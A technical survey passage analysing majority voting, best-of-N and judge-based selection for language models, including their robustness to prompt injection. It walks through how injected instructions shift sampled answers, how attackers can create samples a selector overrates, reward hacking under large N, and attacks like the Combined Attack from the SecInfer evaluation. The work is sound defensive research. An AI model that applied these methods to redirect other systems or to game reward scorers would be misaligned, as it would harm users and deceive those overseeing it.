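Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, relate the required number of samples to the lead of the right answer. Let p(a) be the probability that a sample ends in answer a, whatever reasoning led there, and let a* be the right answer. The lead is

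$$\Delta = p(a^*) - \max_{a \neq a^*} p(a)$$

They prove that if Δ is positive, the vote is right with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

$$N \geq \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

They also prove that no general guarantee can be much better. For some sets of probabilities, a vote among 1/Δ² or fewer samples fails with at least some constant probability.

The square arises because the right answer's expected lead in votes is NΔ, which grows in proportion to N, while the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of N. The lead exceeds the variation once N is larger than about 1/Δ². Halving Δ therefore quadruples the number of samples. (For best-of-N with an ideal reward model, the corresponding number is about 1/Δ.)

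For a 95% chance of a correct vote, the formula gives 17 samples when the lead is 60 percentage points, 150 when it is 20 points and about 3,700 when it is 4 points. This bound is cautious. If there are only two possible answers and each sample is wrong 20% of the time, the lead is 60 points, but seven samples are enough.

If Δ is negative, the vote fails because a wrong answer is likely to win. Huang and colleagues also count Δ = 0 as a failure, though when two answers are exactly level, each is equally likely to win the vote between them.

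An attacker must move more than half of Δ from the right answer to their own to reverse the lead. Suppose that on a clean page a model gives the right answer 80% of the time and a single wrong answer 20% of the time. If an injected instruction moves 44 points to the wrong answer, the split becomes 36 to 64. A vote of five is then wrong 75% of the time and a vote of 21 is wrong 91% of the time, so a defender who draws more samples makes the attack more reliable.

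An attack can also do damage without reversing the lead. If it moves only 25 points, the right answer still leads 55 to 45, but a vote of five is now wrong 41% of the time, up from 6% on the clean page. The number of samples needed, according to the formula, rises from 17 to about 600. An attack that a much larger vote would have defeated can therefore often succeed against a small fixed N.

The defender can't calculate Δ from the samples, because Δ depends on which answer is right. The votes show only how far the leading answer is ahead.

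### Gains and losses in accuracy

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested voting on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Google's PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.5% of the problems with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote among 40 samples, averaged over ten runs. Voting required generating about forty times as much text, although they found that five or ten samples usually gave most of the gain. Later models leave little room for improvement on this test. DeepSeek-v3.2 solved 98 of 100 GSM8K problems with a single sample in a 2026 experiment described below.

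Weighting the votes by the model's own confidence has added little. Wang and colleagues got 74.1% on GSM8K when they weighted each vote by the probability the model assigned to the sample, adjusted for length. Althoubi tried seven kinds of confidence weighting on eight newer models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations beat plain voting after a correction for the number of comparisons. Weighted and plain voting gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

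Voting helps on average but does harm on some questions. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately for two small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, using N = 5 and 200 problems from each of two tests. The second test, MATH-500, has harder math problems. The study also included versions of the models compressed to 4 bits per weight, which fit on small devices. The table shows how often the vote corrected a wrong greedy answer and how often it replaced a right one with a wrong one.

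| Model and test | Greedy answer right | Vote right | Vote corrected an error | Vote introduced an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemma, MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen compressed, MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |

In the last row, voting turned 14 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right. If both outcomes were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that voting made this model worse overall. There is stronger evidence that voting harms some individual problems, since this happened in all eight combinations of model, compression and test.

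The winning answer received at most two of the five votes on 72% of problems for Qwen and 47% for Gemma, and compression raised these figures to 84% and 62%. Among the cases where voting introduced an error, the winner had at most two votes in 80–90%, and the right answer was among the five samples but lost in roughly half. More samples would help on problems where the right answer has a small lead and hurt on those where it trails. Yang and colleagues tested only N = 5, so they can't say how many problems fall into each group.

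*When Self-Consistency Backfires* tests much larger votes, drawing at least 64 samples per question from each of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions. Moving from one sample to a vote of 64 raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. Yet the chance of a right answer fell on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions respectively. These shares include even tiny drops, but the largest drop was 47 percentage points. Average accuracy still rose because a smaller number of large gains, up to 70 points on one question, outweighed the losses.

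This can happen on fewer questions with reasoning models. In Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 models, with eight samples per problem, fewer than half of the samples were right on an average of 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. But the remaining errors were harder to outvote with reasoning on, because wrong answers agreed more often. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The two effects roughly cancelled on that test, where going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

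### Right answers and sound reasoning

Because a vote ignores the reasoning, an increase in accuracy doesn't show that the reasoning has improved. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tried to measure both accuracy and faithfulness on 100 GSM8K problems with four models. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Mehta first asked each model for the answer alone. Each sampled response with reasoning then scored 0 if its answer matched that one and 1 if it didn't, on the theory that reasoning must have mattered if it changed the answer. The faithfulness score is the average over samples.

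| Model | Accuracy at N = 1, 5, 20 | Faithfulness score at N = 1, 5, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect of voting depends on the model, and suggests that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several chains of reasoning. The design doesn't support that explanation. The model generates each of the five samples independently, just as it would a single sample, so the average score per sample shouldn't depend on N except by chance. The jump from 0.27 to 0.89 more likely comes from some other difference between the runs. An accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible on exactly 100 problems, which suggests that some results are missing.

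The accuracy results are weak too. Only one of the eight comparisons between voting and a single sample, GPT-5.2 at N = 5, passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If voting had no effect, eight independent comparisons would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one such result.

The score does not reliably show whether reasoning is sound. A model that can do easy arithmetic without writing it down scores 0 even if its working is correct, while a model whose working introduces a mistake scores 1. It is still unknown whether voting favours faithful reasoning.

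### Confident and harmful mistakes

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compiled a test of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, some taken from earlier sets. A radiologist marked every option that could plausibly lead to serious harm or mismanagement if a doctor acted on it, and choosing such an option counts as a high-risk error. They measured confidence by how consistently a model chose the same option when asked repeatedly, with 1 meaning that every sample agreed. A high-risk error counts as dangerous overconfidence if the model's confidence is at least 0.80.

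For each of eight models, they compared a single greedy answer with a majority vote. Six of the models drew 20 samples per question, while two large DeepSeek models drew five and three. The models answered from memory, with retrieved reference articles, or with a clinician's explanation of the right answer, plus one distracting sentence that the team had added to the explanation.

| Material supplied | Accuracy, single answer and vote | High-risk errors, single answer and vote | Dangerous overconfidence with the vote |
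|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3%, 80.0% | 9.4%, 9.1% | 6.9% |
| Retrieved articles | 80.8%, 81.2% | 7.4%, 6.9% | 4.8% |
| Explanation with a distracting sentence | 94.5%, 94.6% | 2.8%, 2.8% | 2.2% |

Voting changed every rate by less than one percentage point. Most high-risk errors were stable. When the models answered without supplied material, about three-quarters of the high-risk errors that survived the vote met the 0.80 threshold, so a rule that accepted only confident answers would have accepted those errors. Across a wider panel of 34 models, average confidence without supplied material was 95% on right answers and 88% on high-risk errors.

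Giving those 34 models the clinicians' explanations without the distracting sentence cut high-risk errors far more, from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so no hospital could reproduce that result. It still shows that changing what a model is likely to answer can reduce errors more than sampling the same likely answers more often.

### When agreement is a sign of correctness

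Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples that agreed with the majority answer was strongly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using it to estimate how uncertain a model is. This estimate is less reliable on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate computer science course collected from three OpenAI models, with 50 samples per question in each run. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the vote was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

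The largest of the three, GPT-4.1, was the most consistent on GPQA Diamond. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of the results, and in 48% of those the winning answer was wrong. On the same questions, GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often, and the winning answer was wrong in 36% of such cases. Ding also shuffled the options and found that some of the agreement came from the options' positions in the list. The course runs didn't record exact model versions, but a smaller test with recorded versions again found GPT-4.1 more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini and no more accurate.

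Khanbayov and Kurban explain when high agreement can be trusted. Suppose no single wrong answer receives more than 1/L of the total probability of being wrong. That total is at most 1, so any answer with a probability above 1/L must be right. If the wrong probability is split evenly between two answers, L is 2 and any answer above 50% must be right. If it all goes to one answer, L is 1 and no level of agreement is enough.

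They estimated L for three chart-reading models, using the charts on which the most common answer was wrong. The median L ranged from 1.33 to 1.50 across the models, which corresponds to a threshold of 67–75%. Because these are medians, about half of the wrong answers would need a higher threshold. L can only be measured on questions with known answers, and it may differ on others.

Small votes also exaggerate agreement, because part of the winner's share is luck. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the winner among five samples has an average share of 69%, which would pass a threshold of 67%.

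The samples must also be drawn separately. Some systems save computation by repeatedly asking a model for its current answer during one chain of reasoning and stopping when the answer stops changing. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that these answers share most of their preceding reasoning, so they are all wrong when that reasoning is wrong. Five identical answers from one chain are therefore much weaker evidence than five from separate chains.

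Agreement is therefore usable on ordinary inputs if the samples are separate and someone has checked, on labelled questions from the same task, how often answers at each level of agreement are right. Low agreement can help identify answers that a person should review. High agreement is weaker evidence because some errors appear in every sample. Althoubi cites a study by Tan and colleagues of questions on which all fifteen samples had the same wrong meaning. A detector based on how widely the meanings varied did slightly worse than chance at distinguishing those errors from right answers.

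These checks do not carry over to inputs that an attacker has written. By pushing the samples towards one answer, an attacker can bring L close to 1, whatever it was on clean data. In the earlier customer-support example, at least four of five samples would agree on an action 41% of the time with a clean customer file at temperature 1. With the injected sentence in the file, they would agree 90% of the time, and the action would almost always be to deny the request. A rule that accepts any answer with at least 80% agreement would therefore accept the attacker's answer more often than it would accept any answer at all on the clean file.

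## Best-of-N: choosing by score

Best-of-N returns the sample with the highest score, even if no other sample agrees with it. If r(x, y) is the selector's score for answer y to input x, and y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>N</sub> are the samples, the system returns

$$\hat{y} = y_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_{i}\, r(x, y_i)$$

Best-of-N doesn't need to count matching answers, so it works on summaries and emails as well as on numbers and labels. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes another advantage over voting: a strong scorer can find a correct answer even when few samples contain it. This matters for security because a successful attack makes correct answers rare.

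### Four kinds of selector

A preference reward model learns from pairs of answers that people or another model have ranked. In the usual formulation, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

so a lead of two points corresponds to an 88% chance of being preferred. The score isn't a probability that the answer is right. It reflects whatever the people or model doing the ranking tended to like, which can include length and tidy formatting.

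A safety classifier estimates how likely each sample is to be harmful, and the system returns the one with the lowest estimate. This helps against jailbreaks but does little against the poisoned tomato page described earlier, because the word "marigold" is no more harmful than a summary.

A judge model needs no special training. The developer writes instructions that describe the user's task and may warn about injected text. A judge model usually costs more to run than a reward model, and an attacker can try to manipulate it through the candidate answers it reads.

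An exact check is a program, such as a set of tests for generated code. Persuasive wording in an answer does not affect its result, but the program checks only what its programmer thought of, so code can pass every test and still contain a line that an attacker asked for. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests can miss unusual cases and that checkers for maths benchmarks often accept only some of the valid answers. Most exact checks also give only a pass or a fail, so the developer needs another rule for choosing among several passing samples.

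### A perfect selector

Suppose the selector always prefers a good sample to a bad one, and the samples are independent once the input is fixed. If each sample is bad with probability q, best-of-N fails only when all N are bad:

$$P(\text{failure}) = q^N$$

In the earlier voting example, an injected instruction made 64% of samples wrong, and a vote of five went wrong 75% of the time. With a perfect selector, best-of-five would fail only if all five samples were wrong, which would happen 11% of the time (0.64<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.107). Going from 5 samples to 21 raises the vote's failure rate to 91% but lowers best-of-N's to less than one in 10,000.

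An attacker therefore has to corrupt almost every sample to beat a perfect selector. If each sample has a 99% chance of being corrupted, best-of-21 fails 81% of the time.

### Why averages mislead

The formula applies to one input at a time, and q can differ greatly between inputs. Suppose q is 0.99 for half the prompts in a test and 0.5 for the other half. The average is 0.745, and 0.745<sup>10</sup> would predict 5% failures with ten samples. The true figure is

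$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.99^{10}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5^{10}) \approx 45\%$$

Ten samples solve almost all of the easier half of the problems but leave 90% of the harder half unsolved. Reducing the overall failure rate to 5% takes 230 samples.

When prompts differ, the true figure is at least as high as the one predicted from the average. This effect slows the defender here, just as it slowed the attacker who made repeated attempts.

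*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows this pattern in real data from Pythia models on 128 maths problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over all the problems, performance improved much more slowly, as a power law, because on many problems a single attempt almost never succeeded.

Anyone testing best-of-N against attacks should therefore estimate q separately for each attacked input, for example by drawing 100 samples per input. An average q of 0.745 could come from attacks that all work moderately well, which ten samples would mostly defeat. It could also come from a set in which half the attacks almost always work.

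### How many samples are enough

For voting, Huang and colleagues showed that the sufficient number of samples grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival. For best-of-N, they prove that the right answer comes out with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

$$N \geq \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta}$$

With a lead of 20 percentage points and a target of 95%, this gives about 30 samples, compared with 150 for voting.

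The right answer's probability is at least as large as its lead, Δ, so the chance that it appears at least once among N samples is at least 1 − (1 − Δ)<sup>N</sup>. For Δ = 0.2, this bound passes 95% at N = 14, so even N = 30 is conservative.

The theorem assumes that only the right answer gets the highest score. Huang and colleagues argue that this loses no generality, because when Δ is positive the model's own probability for each answer is such a score. But the defender doesn't know those probabilities, and estimating them from samples amounts to voting. Cutting the number of samples from 150 to 30 therefore requires a selector that can already recognise the right answer.

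Huang and colleagues also restrict the comparison to positive Δ, which excludes the cases where best-of-N could help most. If an attack leaves 36% of samples with the right answer and 64% with the same wrong one, Δ is −0.28, and adding samples makes a majority vote less likely to be right. A perfect selector would still reach 95% accuracy with seven samples.

### A selector that makes mistakes

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a selector that passes or rejects each sample. The system returns a random passing sample, or abstains if none passes. Let p be the chance that a sample is clean, τ the chance that the selector passes a clean sample, and f the chance that it passes an attacked one. Each sample then passes with probability s = τp + f(1 − p), and

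$$P(\text{abstains}) = (1-s)^N$$

$$P(\text{returns an attacked sample}) = \frac{f(1-p)}{s}\,\big[1-(1-s)^N\big]$$

The fraction is the share of passing samples that are attacked, and the bracket is the chance that anything passes.

Suppose an attack affects 64% of samples, and the selector rejects 90% of the affected samples and passes 95% of the clean ones. Then p = 0.36, τ = 0.95, f = 0.1 and s = 0.406.

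| N | Returns a clean answer | Returns an attacked answer | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.2% | 6.4% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 54.5% | 10.2% | 35.3% |
| 5 | 78.0% | 14.6% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 83.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Limit for large N | 84.2% | 15.8% | 0% |

Going from one sample to five cuts abstention from 59% to 7% but raises the attack success rate from 6% to 15%, close to its ceiling of 16%. A developer who measured only utility would see a steady improvement. For every extra attack that succeeds, the user gets about 5.3 extra right answers. If abstaining does no harm, drawing more samples is worthwhile only when a successful attack does less than 5.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good, so a system that can send money might do better with a single sample.

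The ceiling depends on both the selector and the attack. To lower it to 1%, the selector would have to reject about 99.5% of attacked samples. If a stronger attack affected 95% of samples, the original selector would still reject nine in ten attacked samples, but at large N it would return the attacker's answer two-thirds of the time.

A selector that rarely passes wrong answers is close to ideal as long as N, the number of samples, is small. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that false passes lower the rate of right answers by at most N times f, where f is the false-pass rate. With ten samples and a false-pass rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point.

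The 16% ceiling holds only when the system picks a passing sample at random, but the abstention rates would be the same under any rule that returns something whenever a sample passes. If the system instead took a vote among the passing samples, and all clean samples gave one answer and all attacked samples another, the attacker's answer would win about 12% of the time with 5 samples and about 1% with 21, because 84% of passing samples are clean. Without the selector, the attacker's answer would usually win the vote.

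Ordinary best-of-N returns the highest-scoring sample, so as N grows, the attack success rate could fall towards zero or rise towards 100%, depending on whether the highest scores go to clean or attacked samples. The selector's average accuracy doesn't determine which happens.

The calculation also treats the selector's mistakes as independent. Attacked samples often resemble each other, so a selector that misses one may miss all of them. Suppose 10% of attacks always get past the selector and the rest never do. The average attack success rate at large N is then 6.5%, but it is 65% for the attacks that get through, and an attacker who finds one can keep using it.

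### When more samples make answers worse

A reward model can also fail by giving its highest scores to bad answers. Suppose that, for some prompt, half the samples are good and score 5, 49% are bad and score 2, and the remaining 1% are bad but score 9 because the reward model overrates them.

| N | Good answer returned | Overrated bad answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 6 | 93% | 6% |
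| 50 | 61% | 39% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The first few samples help because they make it likely that at least one is good. After that, more samples mainly create more chances for an answer that the scorer overrates. The average score of the returned answer rises with each row of the table, so a developer watching only the score would not notice the problem.

Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

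In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K using a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the OASST reward model. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. In one example, the reward model gave one of its highest scores among 1,000 samples to a long, step-by-step answer that was wrong and ignored the required format. For another problem, it ranked a short, correct answer 976th.

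Judge models show the same pattern. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) analyse a simplified mathematical model in which the judge's scoring standard differs from the true one by an adjustable amount. The error keeps falling with more samples if the difference is small, but rises beyond an optimal number of samples if it is large. They also found an optimal number in experiments on GSM8K, where one language model generated the answers and another scored them.

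An attacker can try to create the overrated 1% of samples by injecting text that makes a few samples contain content the selector scores highly. Those samples would be harmless in a vote because they would get only 1% of the votes, but they can determine the output of best-of-100. An attack that changes most samples without making the selector score them above the rest would succeed against voting but fail against best-of-N.

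### How far best-of-N can move the output

Best-of-N returns any given answer at most N times as often as the model produces it in a single sample. If the model leaks a password once in a million samples, then at N = 100 even a selector that always picked a leak when one appeared would return one at most once in 10,000 requests.

Researchers usually summarise the overall shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They take the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, then average those logarithms over the answers that the system returns. A divergence of zero means that the probabilities have not changed.

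To calculate it, let u be the rank of a sample's score among all the samples the model could produce, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a single random sample, every value of u is equally likely. For the highest of N samples, Khalaf and colleagues use the density Nu<sup>N−1</sup>, which concentrates near 1 as N grows. Averaging its logarithm gives

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\ln\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

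The formula is exact if no two samples ever have the same score, which requires that the model never repeats an answer. Models do repeat answers, especially short ones, and the formula then gives an upper limit. This limit is 0.8 for N = 5, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.2 for N = 512, so the shift can grow only slowly with N.

A small shift can still be harmful. In the example above, the share of overrated answers rose from 1% to 63% at N = 100 without breaking either limit. Both limits are also relative to what the model produces on the input it receives, so if an injected instruction has already corrupted 64% of the samples, staying close to that distribution gives no protection.

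Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use similar reasoning to bound how much quality best-of-N loses compared with a better way of answering. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on ordinary samples (the root mean square), and let C measure how rare the better answers are. If a tenth of the samples are good enough, C is about 10. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most about

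$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The first term falls because more samples are more likely to include a good one. The second term grows because selection can make an inaccurately scored answer up to N times as common, which multiplies the mean squared error by up to N and its square root by up to √N.

The N that minimises this bound is proportional to (C/ε)<sup>2/3</sup>. Halving the reward model's error therefore raises the best N by only about 60%. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that the loss does grow with √N in some cases. They warn that the turning point may be impossible to know in advance for a particular prompt.

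### Remedies for over-optimisation

The simplest remedy is to use a smaller N. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, searches for the N at which true quality stops improving. It needs a set of answers scored by both the reward model and a trustworthy source, perhaps a larger model that would take too much compute to run on every request.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as N grows. The theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score increases, but Khalaf and colleagues state it too broadly, for any measure of true quality. If a further 0.01% of samples in the example above were excellent and scored 10, true quality would rise, fall and then rise again at very large N.

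Soft best-of-N keeps all the samples but makes the choice less strict. It returns sample i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

When λ is zero, the system picks a sample at random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. In the three-score example, soft selection with λ = 0.5 returns a good answer about 73% of the time once N exceeds a few hundred, whereas the success rate of ordinary best-of-N falls almost to zero as N grows. But ordinary best-of-N reached 93% with six samples, so soft selection mainly protects against setting N too high.

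Khalaf and colleagues tested the idea with 60,000 responses to one prompt and a reward model deliberately made wrong about its top-scoring answers. When it was wrong about the top 5%, soft selection with a well-chosen λ improved true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N, starting at around 50 samples. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a weaker result for models that control robots. With 75 candidate actions, no single setting was best for both completing the task and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

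Huang, Block and colleagues propose Inference-Time Pessimism, which calculates a cut-off from the scores of the N samples. It then goes through the samples, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off, and returns the first one it accepts. A very high score makes a sample more likely to be returned but doesn't guarantee it. A separate setting, β, controls how cautious the choice is. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, for any fixed β, there is a minimum level of quality that holds however large N becomes.

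They compared this with best-of-N at N = 8,192, using the small model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K compared with the model's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Inference-Time Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
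| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Changing the reward model made much more difference than changing the selection rule. The comparison also gives the new method an advantage, because Huang, Block and colleagues report results at its best β but fix best-of-N at 8,192 samples, far more than it needs. Yu and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with that one, observe that it is hard to beat best-of-N with pessimism when N is well chosen.

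Their own remedy, called caution, lowers the score of unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, and the system subtracts a multiple of the error from the score. They trained it only on GSM8K problems and also tested it on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

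| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues say that accuracy on GSM8K rises steadily with N once they add the penalty, but their figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On the two harder tests, the system did best when it picked the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model. The reward model brought accuracy down to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, which a developer who had checked it only on easy problems would not have expected. Some of the gain may also come from format, since the penalty favours answers laid out as the instructions require.

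Another approach combines scores with votes. Halder and Pehlevan describe a method by Di and colleagues (2025) that keeps only the answers that occur often enough to be plausible, then picks the one with the highest score. The frequency filter would remove the overrated 1% in the example above. But it would not remove an attacker's answer that appears in 64% of the samples, and it might discard the right answer if the attack had made it rare.

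Huang, Block and colleagues, Khalaf and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all ran their experiments on ordinary prompts. Yu and colleagues expect their method, caution, to carry over to safety tasks, but they didn't test that. Caution may have one advantage under attack because it compares each answer with responses that the developer collected beforehand from clean inputs. Inference-Time Pessimism instead stays close to what the model produces on the current input, including any effect of an injected instruction. A summary containing only "marigold" would probably look unfamiliar compared with the clean responses, but a false, fluent verdict on a rival's product might not.

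## Voting, scoring and other methods compared on prompt injection

Most research on selectors uses ordinary prompts, but Liu and colleagues ran voting, best-of-N and several other methods on the same attacked inputs to compare them with SecInfer. Three of their six user tasks have four lettered options: sorting news articles by topic (AG News), exam questions on many subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). In the other three, the model writes its own answer using a story (NarrativeQA), a paragraph (SQuAD_v2) or a set of web sources (SimpleQA).

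Each attack is meant to replace the user's task with one of eight others, such as detecting spam, judging the sentiment of a film review, correcting grammar or printing the single word "COMPROMISE". Liu and colleagues built 100 attacked inputs for each attack on each pair of tasks, so each attack's average over all 48 pairs covers 4,800 inputs.

The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Five of the seven attacks use fixed, hand-written wording. The strongest of these, the Combined Attack, joins several tricks, including a false claim that the model has already finished the user's task. The other two attacks use an automated search that needs the model's weights, so they work only on the two open models.

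### How SecInfer samples and selects

SecInfer draws five samples by default. For each one, it puts a system prompt, chosen at random from a set of five, before the user's request. Every prompt instructs the model to reason in under 150 words and conclude with the answer to the question asked "in the very beginning", which is the user's because the untrusted data comes later. The prompts differ in how they tell the model to reason, such as by breaking the question down or interpreting it slightly differently than usual. The aim is to get at least one sample that the attack hasn't affected. SecInfer can pick the same prompt more than once, so five samples use only about 3.4 different prompts on average.

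On tasks with fixed options, SecInfer uses a program to discard invalid answers and take a vote among the rest. In one example, the user wants the topic of an article about unskilled jobs disappearing, while the injected text asks for the sentiment of a film review. Four of the five samples answer "negative" and one answers C, for business. An ordinary vote would return "negative", but SecInfer returns C because it is the only valid answer.

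On open tasks, SecInfer groups the samples by meaning and takes the one nearest the centre of each group. A judge model, Qwen3-8B by default, is given the user's instruction and these representatives, and picks the one that best fits the instruction or rejects them all. The judge isn't given the untrusted passage, so the attacker's text can reach it only through the samples, but it also can't check an answer against the passage.

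### Results under the Combined Attack

The table gives averages over the six user tasks for Llama 3.1 8B, calculated from Liu and colleagues' figures for each task. U and UA mix accuracy with word overlap, so they are useful only for comparing rows. The times are for one GH200 processor.

| Method | U | UA | ASR | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54% | 7% | 70% | 0.087 |
| Two worked examples | 53% | 22% | 36% | 0.117 |
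| Four worked examples | 51% | 23% | 34% | 0.129 |
| One chain-of-thought answer | 47% | 28% | 29% | 0.137 |
| Iterative refinement | 58% | 14% | 37% | 0.458 |
| Self-consistency | 57% | 20% | 41% | 0.622 |
| Best-of-N | 57% | 45% | 13% | 0.719 |
| SecInfer | 58% | 54% | 0% | 0.612 |

The last three methods take similar amounts of time but have very different attack success rates, so the amount of computation can't explain the ranking. Self-consistency takes seven times as long as the undefended model and still gives the attacker's answer 41% of the time.

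Half of the worked examples paired an attacked input with the correct response, but the attack still succeeded about a third of the time. Using four examples also cut accuracy on clean news articles from 79% to 48%.

SecInfer gave similar results on the larger models. Under the same attack, it lowered GPT-4.1's average ASR from 67% to 0% and raised its UA from 7% to 72%, close to its U of 76%.

On the three tasks with fixed options, the filter guarantees SecInfer's zero. None of the eight injected tasks has a lettered option as its answer, so the program always discards the attacker's answer. Any voting system could add this filter with almost no overhead. UA is more informative for these tasks, and SecInfer still does much better on it than ordinary voting. On news articles, for example, UA was 81% with SecInfer and 22% with self-consistency.

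### Problems with the baselines

The next table gives U, UA and ASR, in that order, for three of the baselines on each task.

| User's task | One chain-of-thought answer | Self-consistency | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 83%, 19%, 37% | 81%, 22%, 35% | 82%, 71%, 15% |
| MMLU | 14%, 12%, 35% | 47%, 21%, 42% | 48%, 37%, 10% |
| GPQA | 4%, 5%, 34% | 28%, 15%, 45% | 28%, 21%, 13% |
| NarrativeQA | 51%, 46%, 17% | 51%, 21%, 34% | 50%, 38%, 13% |
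| SQuAD_v2 | 67%, 45%, 25% | 71%, 23%, 44% | 71%, 54%, 6% |
| SimpleQA | 62%, 42%, 24% | 62%, 19%, 45% | 63%, 49%, 21% |

Voting had a higher ASR than a single chain-of-thought answer on five of the six tasks. A vote can amplify an attack that succeeds on most of the samples, but the prompts may also explain the gap. The chain-of-thought prompt was one of SecInfer's five prompts, so it included a reminder to answer the question at the beginning. Liu and colleagues mention no such reminder for self-consistency and say only that they followed Wang and colleagues' implementation on tasks with fixed options.

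When Liu and colleagues repeated the user's instruction after the data as a reminder, without asking for reasoning, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 70% to 77%. Such a reminder may help only when the model reasons before it answers. To separate the effect of the prompt's wording from the effect of voting, someone would have to run the vote with exactly the same prompt as the single answer.

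The low temperature also makes this a weak test of voting. Liu and colleagues report a setting of 0.1 for Llama. A token that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at temperature 1, but about 22,000 times as likely at 0.1. Five samples from the same prompt would therefore be nearly identical, and voting among them would change little. This affects SecInfer less because it varies the prompt.

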